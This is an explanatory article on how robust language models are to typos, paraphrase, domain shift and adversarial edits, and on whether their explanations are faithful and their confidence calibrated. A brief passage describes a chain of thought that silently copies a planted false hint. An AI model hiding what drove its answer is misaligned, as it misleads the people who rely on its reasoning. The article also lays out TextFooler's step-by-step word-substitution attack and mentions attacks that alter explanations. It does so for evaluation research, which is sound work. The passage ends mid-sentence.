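# Robustness of language models and the trust people place in their explanations

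## What do robustness, explanation and trust mean here?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and applies them to new text. Some language models sort documents into categories, while others answer questions, summarise, translate or write code. Their output can change when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a misspelt word, a rephrased question or text from an unfamiliar source. Robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct despite such changes. Many systems also show an explanation of why the model produced its output, and people may use it to decide whether to accept the answer. This decision is hard because an explanation can be convincing even when the answer is wrong, or poor even when it is right.

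### How a model produces an answer

An encoder classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the standard design. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, puts a special marker in front of them and turns each into a list of numbers. A stack of layers (12 in the smaller version of BERT, 24 in the larger) then updates every list in the light of all the others, to its left and to its right. After the last layer, the marker's own list, $h$, stands for the text as a whole. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the remaining step as

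$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ a label, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the model acquires in training, and softmax is a function that converts raw scores into probabilities adding up to one. All of this happens in a single pass. Training has two stages. The model first learns to predict a random 15% of the tokens in ordinary text from the rest; developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on texts that already carry the right labels.

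A large language model (LLM) generates text one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, based only on the tokens so far. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Users put their task in a prompt, which the LLM continues. If the prompt asks whether a review is positive, the continuation contains the label.

An encoder classifier outputs only probabilities, so any explanation has to come from a further calculation. An LLM can write its own explanation, but it generates the explanation by the same process as its answers, and the wording of the prompt can affect both.

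### What can change in the input

A short film review might read, "The plot is unpredictable, the acting is superb, and I would happily watch it again." The right label is "positive".

Suppose the reviewer accidentally types "supurb" for "superb". This small change doesn't affect the correct label, and a robust classifier still outputs that label.

If the classifier had instead been trained on reviews of kitchen appliances, where "unpredictable" is a criticism, the word might push its output for the original review towards "negative". This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Appliance reviews are in-domain for this classifier and film reviews are out-of-domain. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023; NLP is natural language processing, the field that builds these systems) writes the shift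 in inputs as $P_0(X) \neq \tilde{P}(X)$, meaning that the probability of a given text differs between the two settings. The mix of correct labels can shift too. For LLMs, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists unfamiliar subject matter, unfamiliar style and unfamiliar or mixed languages as separate sources of difficulty.

An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses or alters on purpose to make the model fail. An attacker might try one near-synonym after another in the film review until the output flips to "negative", while any human reader would still take the text as praise. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, define the result as a text $x'$ that satisfies

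$$S(x, x') \geq \theta \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \neq f(x')$$

where $f$ is the model, $S$ measures how similar the two texts are and $\theta$ is the least similarity that counts. The very same misspelling could be an accident or an attack; what differs is how it came about. Failures on random typos give an idea of ordinary use, whereas failures under attack show how badly things can go close to the original text.

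Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, bring all these cases under one measure, robust accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D'}[f(x') = y']$$

This is the share of correct answers on a new collection of texts $D'$, which may be altered texts or texts from a different source. A model may do badly on $D'$ because it has picked up spurious correlations, features that go along with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. If most training reviews of one director's films happened to be positive, the director's name alone might push the model toward a positive label.

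Judging robustness depends on deciding which edits ought not to matter. Changing "superb" to "passable" may well change the right label, in which case a robust model should change its output. Wang and colleagues warn that many supposedly harmless edits do alter the correct label, or leave human raters disagreeing about it. A model that "fails" on such an edit may not have made a mistake.

LLMs make the definition harder to apply. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness in terms of performance, consistency and reliability, and requires an LLM to stay accurate however the user phrases the question. Consistency alone does not make a model robust as defined here, since a model can give the same wrong answer to every phrasing. The input now includes instructions and worked examples as well as the text in question. Because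 LLMs train on so much data, it's often unclear what would count as out-of-domain, or whether the model was trained on the test questions. When answers are open-ended, there may also be no reliable way to score whether they are correct.

### What an explanation can look like

A user may meet any of four kinds of explanation.

- An attribution scores each input word by its contribution to the output. On screen it usually appears as shading, so that "superb" might be dark, "happily" lighter and "the" blank. A separate method typically calculates the scores after the model has produced its label.
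- A rationale is the part of the input that the system presents as the reason for the output, here perhaps "the acting is superb". Unlike an attribution, it has no shades: a word is in or out. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, list three things that researchers ask of one: that it be short, that it be enough on its own to support the label, and that it leave no supporting evidence behind. They also report an objection to the word "rationale", which suggests a human-like intention, and use "highlight" instead.
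- A free-text justification puts the reason in sentences and can bring in facts from outside the input. One of Wiegreffe and Marasović's examples concerns a race dog. One sentence has it running on a track, another has it running around its yard, and the label is "contradiction". The justification is that race tracks are not usually in people's yards. No amount of highlighting could supply that.
- A chain of thought is the reasoning that an LLM writes out before its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate it with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides, works out the third side as 13 cm, adds the three and answers 30 cm.

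A chain of thought and a justification written after the answer can look identical. But because an LLM draws on everything written so far, only the chain of thought, which comes before the answer, can help produce it.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how well it reflects what determined the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for often confusing the two, which they considered dangerous. If a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reason, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Such explanations are also easy to produce. A second model trained to imitate explanations people have written will give plausible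 ones, with no guarantee that they have any connection to the first model's prediction.

On their account, therefore, asking readers to rate explanations cannot test faithfulness. Readers need the explanation because they don't know how the model reached its output, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. An explanation can also help readers make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would do well with this system because the silly-looking explanations would make them suspicious of the wrong answers, even though the shading would never reflect what decided an answer.

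A third property, explanation stability, is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under small input changes that leave the output unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests assume a model reaches similar outputs on similar inputs by similar reasoning. This assumption links stability to faithfulness, because if it holds, an explanation that changes across such inputs must be wrong for at least one of them. But the assumption can fail. Manna and Sett point out that an attribution may change because the model's way of reaching the label has changed.

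Chains of thought need more detailed criteria. Barez and colleagues ask that the written steps affect the conclusion, that the conclusion come from those steps and not from something else, and that the steps omit no critical cause. In their example of a failure, the prompt for a triangle problem includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32 cm. A model may copy that figure into its last step and answer "32 cm" without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, though less strictly, because a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then have to show that bad reasoning.

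*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning compresses what happens inside the model, so some apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness. Its practical standard is whether an observer could use the text to reproduce the model's prediction. Barez and colleagues don't demand every internal step either, so the disagreement is over which omissions matter. Omitting routine arithmetic does little harm, but omitting the one cue that flipped the answer misleads the reader about what the model would output without it, whether the explanation is called unfaithful or incomplete. Jacovi and Goldberg had already urged researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and kind of input, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

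### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controls. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which with a language model usually means adopting the model's answer.

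Trust as an attitude influences behaviour but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it because setting it up takes too long. Some researchers instead define trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions in its simple model of trust in AI, where people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ask readers of a chain of thought three different questions: whether they would trust the system with similar judgments, whether they agree with this one, and whether the reasoning contains an error. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because a reader who already held the same view can agree without relying on the system.

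People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. With language models, the equivalent of the crew's error is overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer.

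Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. This requires more than knowing the system's overall accuracy. Someone who knows that a model is right 80% of the time, and trusts every answer to that degree, is right about the average but can't tell the good answers from the bad.

### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) uses the term "contract" for what a person trusts a model to do, such as give correct labels or treat two groups of people equally. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person can trust a model that isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

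On this view, trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a user trusts a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. If the predictions got worse but the interface stayed the same, the user would trust them just as much. That trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent, in which case the user is lucky. Researchers could test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring it again. Distrust is likewise warranted when untrustworthiness causes it, and such distrust is a good outcome.

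Trust in a model can be warranted in two ways. A user may understand how the model reached its output and judge that reasoning sound, much as a patient might believe a doctor who cites good studies. This requires faithful explanations. Or the user may rely on the model's record, as with a doctor whose diagnoses have usually been right. That record is a good guide only if the test cases resemble the cases to come, and under distribution shift they don't.

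Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires risk, a demanding standard that much research on explanations fails to meet. By this standard, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where a mistake would not affect them, does not measure trust. Their answers may still reflect their attitudes, but are weak evidence of what they would do when an error could hurt them.

### Four conditions

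A model and its explanations serve a reader well when four conditions hold. First, the model still performs well when the input comes from a new source or changes in ways that should not matter. Second, the explanation is stable. For attributions, researchers can check this with the flip rate, the share of inputs whose most important word changes after a small edit. Third, the explanation is faithful. Fourth, the reader adopts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Each condition can fail while the other three hold, as some invented cases with the film review show.

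1. The output fails. The classifier that learned from appliance reviews labels the film review "negative". Its attribution picks out "unpredictable", which really is the word that decided the matter, and goes on picking it out when a typo appears elsewhere in the text. The reader sees that an unpredictable plot is no fault in a film and rejects the label.
2. The explanation is unstable. A better classifier labels the review "positive", and "superb" and "happily" contribute almost equally. Replacing "plot" with "story" leaves the label alone but nudges "happily" into first place. Both attributions are accurate for their own version of the text, and the reader rightly accepts the label both times.
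3. The explanation is unfaithful. An LLM labels the review "positive" in every rewording and always adds that the reviewer admires the acting. In fact the label depends on the remark about watching the film again. The reader adopts the right label and comes to no harm, at least until she uses the justification to guess what the model will do with a review that pans the acting.
4. The reader responds wrongly. The label is right, and the attribution is stable and faithful: it shades "superb" and "happily" and little else. The reader finds this too crude to take seriously and files the review as negative. With a correct output, the mistake can only be one of rejection; overreliance needs a wrong answer to adopt.

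## How well do language models hold up on shifted and adversarial text?

Most tests of a language model start from held-out accuracy, which is how often the model is correct on data that developers set aside before training. This data comes from the same source as the training data, so relying on patterns specific to that source also raises the score. Robustness tests therefore use text that deliberately differs from the training data.

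### Changing the source, then changing the text

The simplest test is domain transfer. In a typical set-up from *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), a classifier trained on film reviews labels 4,750 short social media posts, which differ from the reviews in topic, style and length. The posts originally had three possible labels, and the researchers dropped the neutral ones because a change in the task could also have lowered accuracy.

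A single new source may happen to be easy or hard. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) therefore tests how well a detector tells machine-written text from human-written text in each of ten domains in turn, each time training it on the other nine. In all ten rounds, the ordinary detector fell well short of its in-domain performance. Pooling several collections for training did not fully close the gap.

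A drop on a new source doesn't reveal what went wrong, because everything about the text changes at once. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a narrower test. Someone who knows the task well edits a test text slightly, so that the right label changes. One negative film review likes the premise and the gags but complains that the film never connects with its audience. In the edited version the film does connect, and the right label becomes "positive", although much of the wording is the same. The original $x$ and its edited versions form a contrast set $C(x)$, and a model $f$ is consistent on it only if

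$$f(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

where $y'$ is the correct label for the text $x'$.

BERT scored 93.8% on the original film reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits had not made the reviews harder for people. Other systems did worse, including one that answers questions about paragraphs, whose score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, because nobody can write out every text close to the original.

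*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts its method from software testing. With its tool, CheckList, a developer lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling typos or negation, and generates many small tests for each. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels. An invariance test makes an edit that should not change the output, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. A directional test makes an edit with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make the output more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled text, which helps when the text comes from a new source. However, they check only whether the outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct.

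Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on the late-2019 versions of commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and its successor RoBERTa. Swapping two neighbouring letters changed the output for between 3.8% and 10.4% of tweets, depending on the system. Negation caused far more errors. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", every system except RoBERTa failed more than 84% of the time, including BERT, which had an accuracy of 92.7% on a standard test.

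### Searching for an edit that works

None of these tests uses the model's output to choose edits, but an attacker can. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built a program called TextFooler that replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's label changes. It works in four steps.

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. The importance of a word $w$ in a text $X$ is $I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$, where $F_Y$ is the probability of the correct label $Y$ and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word. If the deletion flips the label, the rise in the new label's probability counts too.
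2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and drops those that are a different part of speech.
3. It tries each remaining candidate in the text. A separate program scores how close the new text is in meaning to the old one, and TextFooler discards candidates that score too low.
4. If any surviving candidate flips the label, it keeps the one closest to the original meaning and stops. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word.

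TextFooler needs the model's output probabilities but no access to its inner workings. It cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, querying the model an average of 166 times per review and changing about one word in six.

Most of the altered reviews seem to have kept their meaning. In a sample aimed at an older classifier, people's labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. The figure was 85% for a task about pairs of sentences. A minority of the model's apparent errors may therefore be due to bad edits, like the one that turned "shows the ransom money" into "testify the ransom money", but these are too few to explain a fall of 74 points.

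The altered texts were also closely tailored to the model they were meant to fool. Jin and colleagues gave BERT longer film reviews that had fooled one of the older classifiers, and it labelled 87.9% of them correctly. An attacker who can't query a model therefore has a much harder job.

These results come from earlier work on encoder classifiers, but researchers have also applied the technique to LLMs. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) compares several word-substitution attacks on LLMs, including one that prompts the LLM to replace words with synonyms. This kind of search can also aim to change the explanation without changing the label. Attackers also write prompts to bypass LLMs' safeguards, but those attacks concern what a model can be made to produce rather than whether its answers are correct.

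### Average case and worst case

A classifier might label 95 of 100 texts correctly, 92 after random typos, and only 35 when a search picks the worst typos for each text. This could happen even if both tests permit the same edits. For example, 5 texts might be mislabeled whatever the edit, 35 labeled correctly under every permitted edit, and the other 60 mislabeled under one permitted edit in twenty. A random edit would then spoil $60 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 3$ texts on average, leaving 92 correct. A search that keeps trying until it finds a bad edit would spoil all 60, leaving 35.

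If $T(x_i)$ is the set of permitted edits of text $x_i$, and $y_i$ is its correct label, the two measures are

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr_{x' \sim T(x_i)}\left[f(x') = y_i\right] \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{x' \in T(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. The average hides how many texts have a weak spot somewhere. An attacker wouldn't even need a clever search to find one in this example. Fourteen random tries on a vulnerable text have slightly better than even odds of success, because $0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$.

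Jin and colleagues found a similar gap on real reviews. BERT kept 11.5% accuracy when their program ranked the words to replace, and 68.3% when it picked them at random. The true average would be higher than 68.3%, because the program still chose the most damaging synonym for each random word. The true worst case may be below 11.5%, since another search might find edits that this one missed.

Which number to use depends on who writes the text. A firm that sorts honest letters from customers can use 92, but 35 is more realistic for a spam filter, because spammers retry until something gets through.

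### Shortcuts as a common cause

A model that does well on held-out text can still fail on a near-copy of it, often because it has learned a shortcut. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), following an earlier review, defines a shortcut as "when a model used a spurious correlation as the basis for its ...".

Gardner and colleagues describe a shortcut in a popular dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in the examples where it does follow. A model can therefore rule out that label whenever it sees "cat" and still do well on the held-out test, because the test examples have the same gap. The rule fails on text from another source, where "cat" also appears in sentences that do follow. Attackers can exploit the rule too. A search like TextFooler's looks for the words that most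 influence the output, and if the model depends on a cue word, replacing that word may be enough to change the prediction, even though the rest of the text still supports the right label.

Gardner and colleagues tested grammar programs on pairs of sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The final phrase describes the eating in the first sentence and the spaghetti in the second. One program that scored 95.7% on a standard grammar test got both sentences in a pair right only 17.3% of the time. It mostly relied on the words before the phrase instead of what the phrase contained.

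LLMs also take shortcuts. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* cites a finding that some LLMs add three-digit numbers by looking only one digit ahead, which usually works for two numbers but fails as more are added. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers trained an LLM agent that could call a search engine or run code, and added a meaningless tag to some of the factual questions, where searching helps. When the tag appeared in maths problems, the agent made many more needless searches. A code-related tag added to maths training had little or no such effect on factual questions, so a correlation in the data doesn't always become a shortcut.

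Language models can fail even when they don't rely on shortcuts. For example, a typo can split a familiar word into tokens the model has rarely seen together, which may lower its accuracy.

### Where large language models stand

A few years ago, small changes in a prompt's layout could sharply lower an LLM's score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites gaps of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B between formats that differed only in details such as spacing. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the larger Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45.48 points higher with the best. Many researchers expected the problem to disappear in bigger models with broader training.

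*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks were edited in four ways: noise in the words (typos, split or merged words), padding (stray quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt), extra context (a persona, an emotional phrase) and paraphrase. Human experts and an LLM checked samples of the edits and judged that 99.8% kept everything needed to answer. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from the clean questions to the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

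| Model | Word noise | Padding | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding affected the two commercial models much less, but word noise lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points. Each edit type applied to all the questions at once, so these are not worst cases in the sense used above. A search that could choose a different edit for each question would lower scores further. The effects of edits also add up, and pairs of them lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B by as much as 45% on one benchmark.

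GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures may understate what it can do. More reasoning may not make a model much more robust, though. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly when it wrote out a chain of thought, but three kinds of word noise still lowered its score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without the chain of thought.

Romanou and colleagues also asked how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording. They recorded whether each answer was correct ($Y$) for every question under every edit, and split the variance into two parts:

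$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ reflects questions that are reliably easy or hard for the model, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ reflects questions whose result flips when the wording changes. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Each prompt ran only once, so some of that share may come from randomness in generation. The share also doesn't measure how much total variance there is, so a model that rarely errs can have a high share and still be the better choice.

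The evidence on paraphrase is mixed. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two models with about 7 billion parameters each lost 6 to 10 points on school science questions that the other had reworded. The losses in *Brittlebench* were mostly below 1 point, with GPT-5 the main exception. However, GPT-4o wrote those paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer while rewording them. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models are usually more consistent across paraphrases, but still not fully consistent.

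Some recent models pass a paraphrase test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models a choice between attending first to a living being or to an object, then repeated 262 of the scenarios with new wording. It found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living being first. This is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy, and it covers only rewrites that two judges had approved.

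Sensitivity to wording also affects which model looks best. In *Brittlebench*, a single edit changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. But *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased six benchmarks, tested 34 models, and found that their order stayed largely the same. These results are compatible because quotation marks and blank lines, rather than paraphrasing, disturbed the *Brittlebench* rankings most, and six models of similar strength change order more easily than 34 that range from weak to strong.

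Language models are also still sensitive to prompt format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Scoring may explain part of this sensitivity. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 outputs from four models under five prompt formats and found that much of the difference in accuracy came from answers that the scoring program could not read. A person might have understood those answers, but an unreadable answer is a real failure when another program has to use it.

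The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) concludes that broad training protects LLMs against mild domain shifts, but that performance can drop abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. Some of its evidence comes from tests of models trained on one domain at a time, which are a weak guide to today's LLMs. It is therefore less clear whether LLMs are robust to new domains than whether they are robust to typos.

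### Confidence

Low robustness would be less of a problem if a model's confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. Confidence can be computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to labels or tokens, or it can be stated, as when an LLM writes "90%" after its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time (*RAudit*, 2026). Calibrated trust is a separate concept that describes the person using the model.

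The usual measure is expected calibration error. As *Robustness in Large Language Models* explains, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, and then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into bin $b$. If a model gives all its answers with 95% confidence and 75% of them are right, the error is 0.20.

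Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier LLMs and asked for their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four types of question. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) singles out Opus 4.6 as well calibrated, while many other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, reported confidence close to the maximum.

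Calibration tends to get worse under distribution shift, and some methods for repairing it also work less well. One common method adjusts a model's confidence figures to fit its past record, without changing the model itself. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), standard adjustments of this kind made calibration worse on 3,208 forecasting questions from a platform they had not been fitted to. A new method did better on those questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trained LLMs on maths problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Calibration improved on science and trivia questions as well, but noticeable errors remained. Good calibration is therefore possible under shift, but a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

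Deliberate edits to a question can change a model's answer while barely lowering its stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, adapted TextFooler to lower an LLM's stated confidence. On medical exam questions, with GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step, average confidence fell only from 96.4% to 95.7%, but 12.1% of the originally correct answers changed. A rougher attack, which also swapped and removed words, changed 24.0% of the correct answers, while confidence fell from 96.6% to 94.8%. Removing a word can alter a question, so some of those changes may have been reasonable. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and other prompts and models in the same experiments showed much larger falls in confidence.

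How a model's confidence is distributed over its errors can matter more to a user than the number of errors. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models with 90% accuracy are not interchangeable. In an invented example, two models each get 10 of 100 answers wrong. The first gives every answer with 95% confidence. The second gives 85 answers with 98% confidence, 2 of them wrong, and 15 answers with about 45% confidence, 8 of them wrong. A user of the second model can check the 15 doubtful answers and be left with 2 errors. The first model's confidence doesn't show which answers are doubtful, so its user has to check all 100 or accept all 10 errors.

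Distribution shift can lower a language model's performance while leaving its confidence high. In an experiment with detectors of machine-written text, an ordinary detector performed worse on unfamiliar domains, yet 99.4% of its 10,000 predictions there carried at least 95% confidence. A reviewer who checked only the predictions below that level would have looked at about 60 texts.

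## Do explanations stay the same when the text changes slightly?

When a classifier highlights words to explain its label, a small edit to the text can change the label, the highlighting, or both. Robust accuracy evaluates only the label. To check the highlighting as well, researchers need a way to score each word's importance and a way to compare the scores before and after the edit.

### Leaving out one word at a time

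Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score words. As in TextFooler's first step, a program deletes each word in turn and records how far the label's probability falls. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, write the importance of a word $w_i$ in a text $x$ in essentially this form:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(w_i; x) = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i})$$

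Here $\hat{y}$ is the label that the model gives the full text, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word. A text of $n$ words takes $n+1$ runs of the model. The method needs only output probabilities, so it also works on a model that a company can access only through a supplier's interface.

Suppose a classifier reads the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. If the reviewer mistypes "acting" as "actnig", the probability falls to 0.88. The table shows what happens when the program deletes the two most important words, with each word's importance in brackets.

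| | Original review | Review with the typo |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Without "superb" | 0.55 (0.35) | 0.70 (0.18) |
| Without "but" | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.62 (0.26) |

The label is "positive" for both versions, but the most important word changes from "superb" to "but". A user who saw both would get two different reasons for the same label.

This can happen because the label and the top word depend on different things. The label stays "positive" as long as the probability is above 0.5, and 0.88 is well clear of that. The top word depends on the difference between importance scores, and the probability for the full text cancels out of that difference:

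$$\mathrm{Imp}(a; x) - \mathrm{Imp}(b; x) = P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-b}) - P(\hat{y} \mid x_{-a})$$

The top word is the one whose removal leaves the lowest probability. If an edit shifts each importance score by at most $\delta$, the top word is guaranteed to stay on top only when it leads the runner-up by more than $2\delta$. In the example, "superb" led by 0.25, but its score fell by 0.17 while the score for "but" rose by 0.16.

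So the ranking depends entirely on the model's outputs for texts with a word missing, such as "The plot drags, but the acting is". A classifier trained on whole reviews has seen few fragments like that. *LIME-LLM* (2026) says that "broken" inputs of this kind cause unstable explanations and misleading attributions.

Neighbouring words also tend to carry overlapping evidence, which makes it hard to rank them by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a classifier five times on short film reviews, changing only the random seed. The order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent token pairs. The scores came from attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly a model draws on each token, and the paper calls this evidence preliminary. Real reviews usually have several competing cues. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training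 Randomness* (2026) tested a much easier case, ten-word sentences in which a single word separated the two classes. When the words stayed in their normal order, explanations were almost perfectly stable across equivalent models.

### Comparing two sets of scores

The flip rate counts how often the most important word changes. For $N$ texts $x_i$ and their edited versions $\tilde{x}_i$,

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{top}(x_i) \neq \mathrm{top}(\tilde{x}_i)\right]$$

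where $\mathrm{top}(x)$ is the word with the highest importance. This suits an interface that highlights a single word. However, it ignores everything below first place, and it treats a change between two nearly equal words like any other.

Top-5 overlap compares the five most important words in each version, $T$ and $\tilde{T}$, regardless of their order:

$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{|T \cap \tilde{T}|}{|T \cup \tilde{T}|}$$

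If four of the five words stay the same, the two lists contain six different words between them, and the overlap is $4/6$, or 0.67.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the words. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. It is 1 for an identical order, close to 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one.

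The three measures can give different results for the same edit. The invented review has eight words. If the typo swaps the top two words in the importance ranking, "superb" and "but", and leaves the other six in order, the edit counts as a failure under the flip rate, but the top-5 overlap is a perfect 1 and the rank correlation is $1 - 12/504 \approx 0.98$. A user who sees only the top word highlighted gets a new explanation, while a user who sees shading over the whole sentence might barely notice the change. *XAI-Arena* (2026) uses rank correlation, top-$k$ overlap and cosine similarity (which compares the scores themselves).

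Replacing a word in the text also makes the ranked lists harder to compare, because the old word can't appear in the new list. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, use rank-biased overlap, a measure that can compare lists with different words and gives more weight to the top ranks.

They also found that some explanations change even when the text stays the same. They studied LIME, a popular method that deletes random sets of words, fits a simple model to the resulting outputs and uses its coefficients as importance scores. When they changed only the number of random samples, the average similarity to the default explanation was between 71.5% and 84.0%, depending on the dataset, and was lowest for long film reviews. Experiments that test how an edit changes LIME's explanations therefore need this baseline to separate the effect of the edit from noise in the method.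 Leave-one-out has no random sampling, so its scores for the same text don't change if the model always gives the same output for that text.

### Edits chosen to change the explanation

Attacks like TextFooler look for edits that change the label. Several research groups later turned the goal around and looked for edits that keep the label but change the attribution. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built TextExplanationFooler, which searches for

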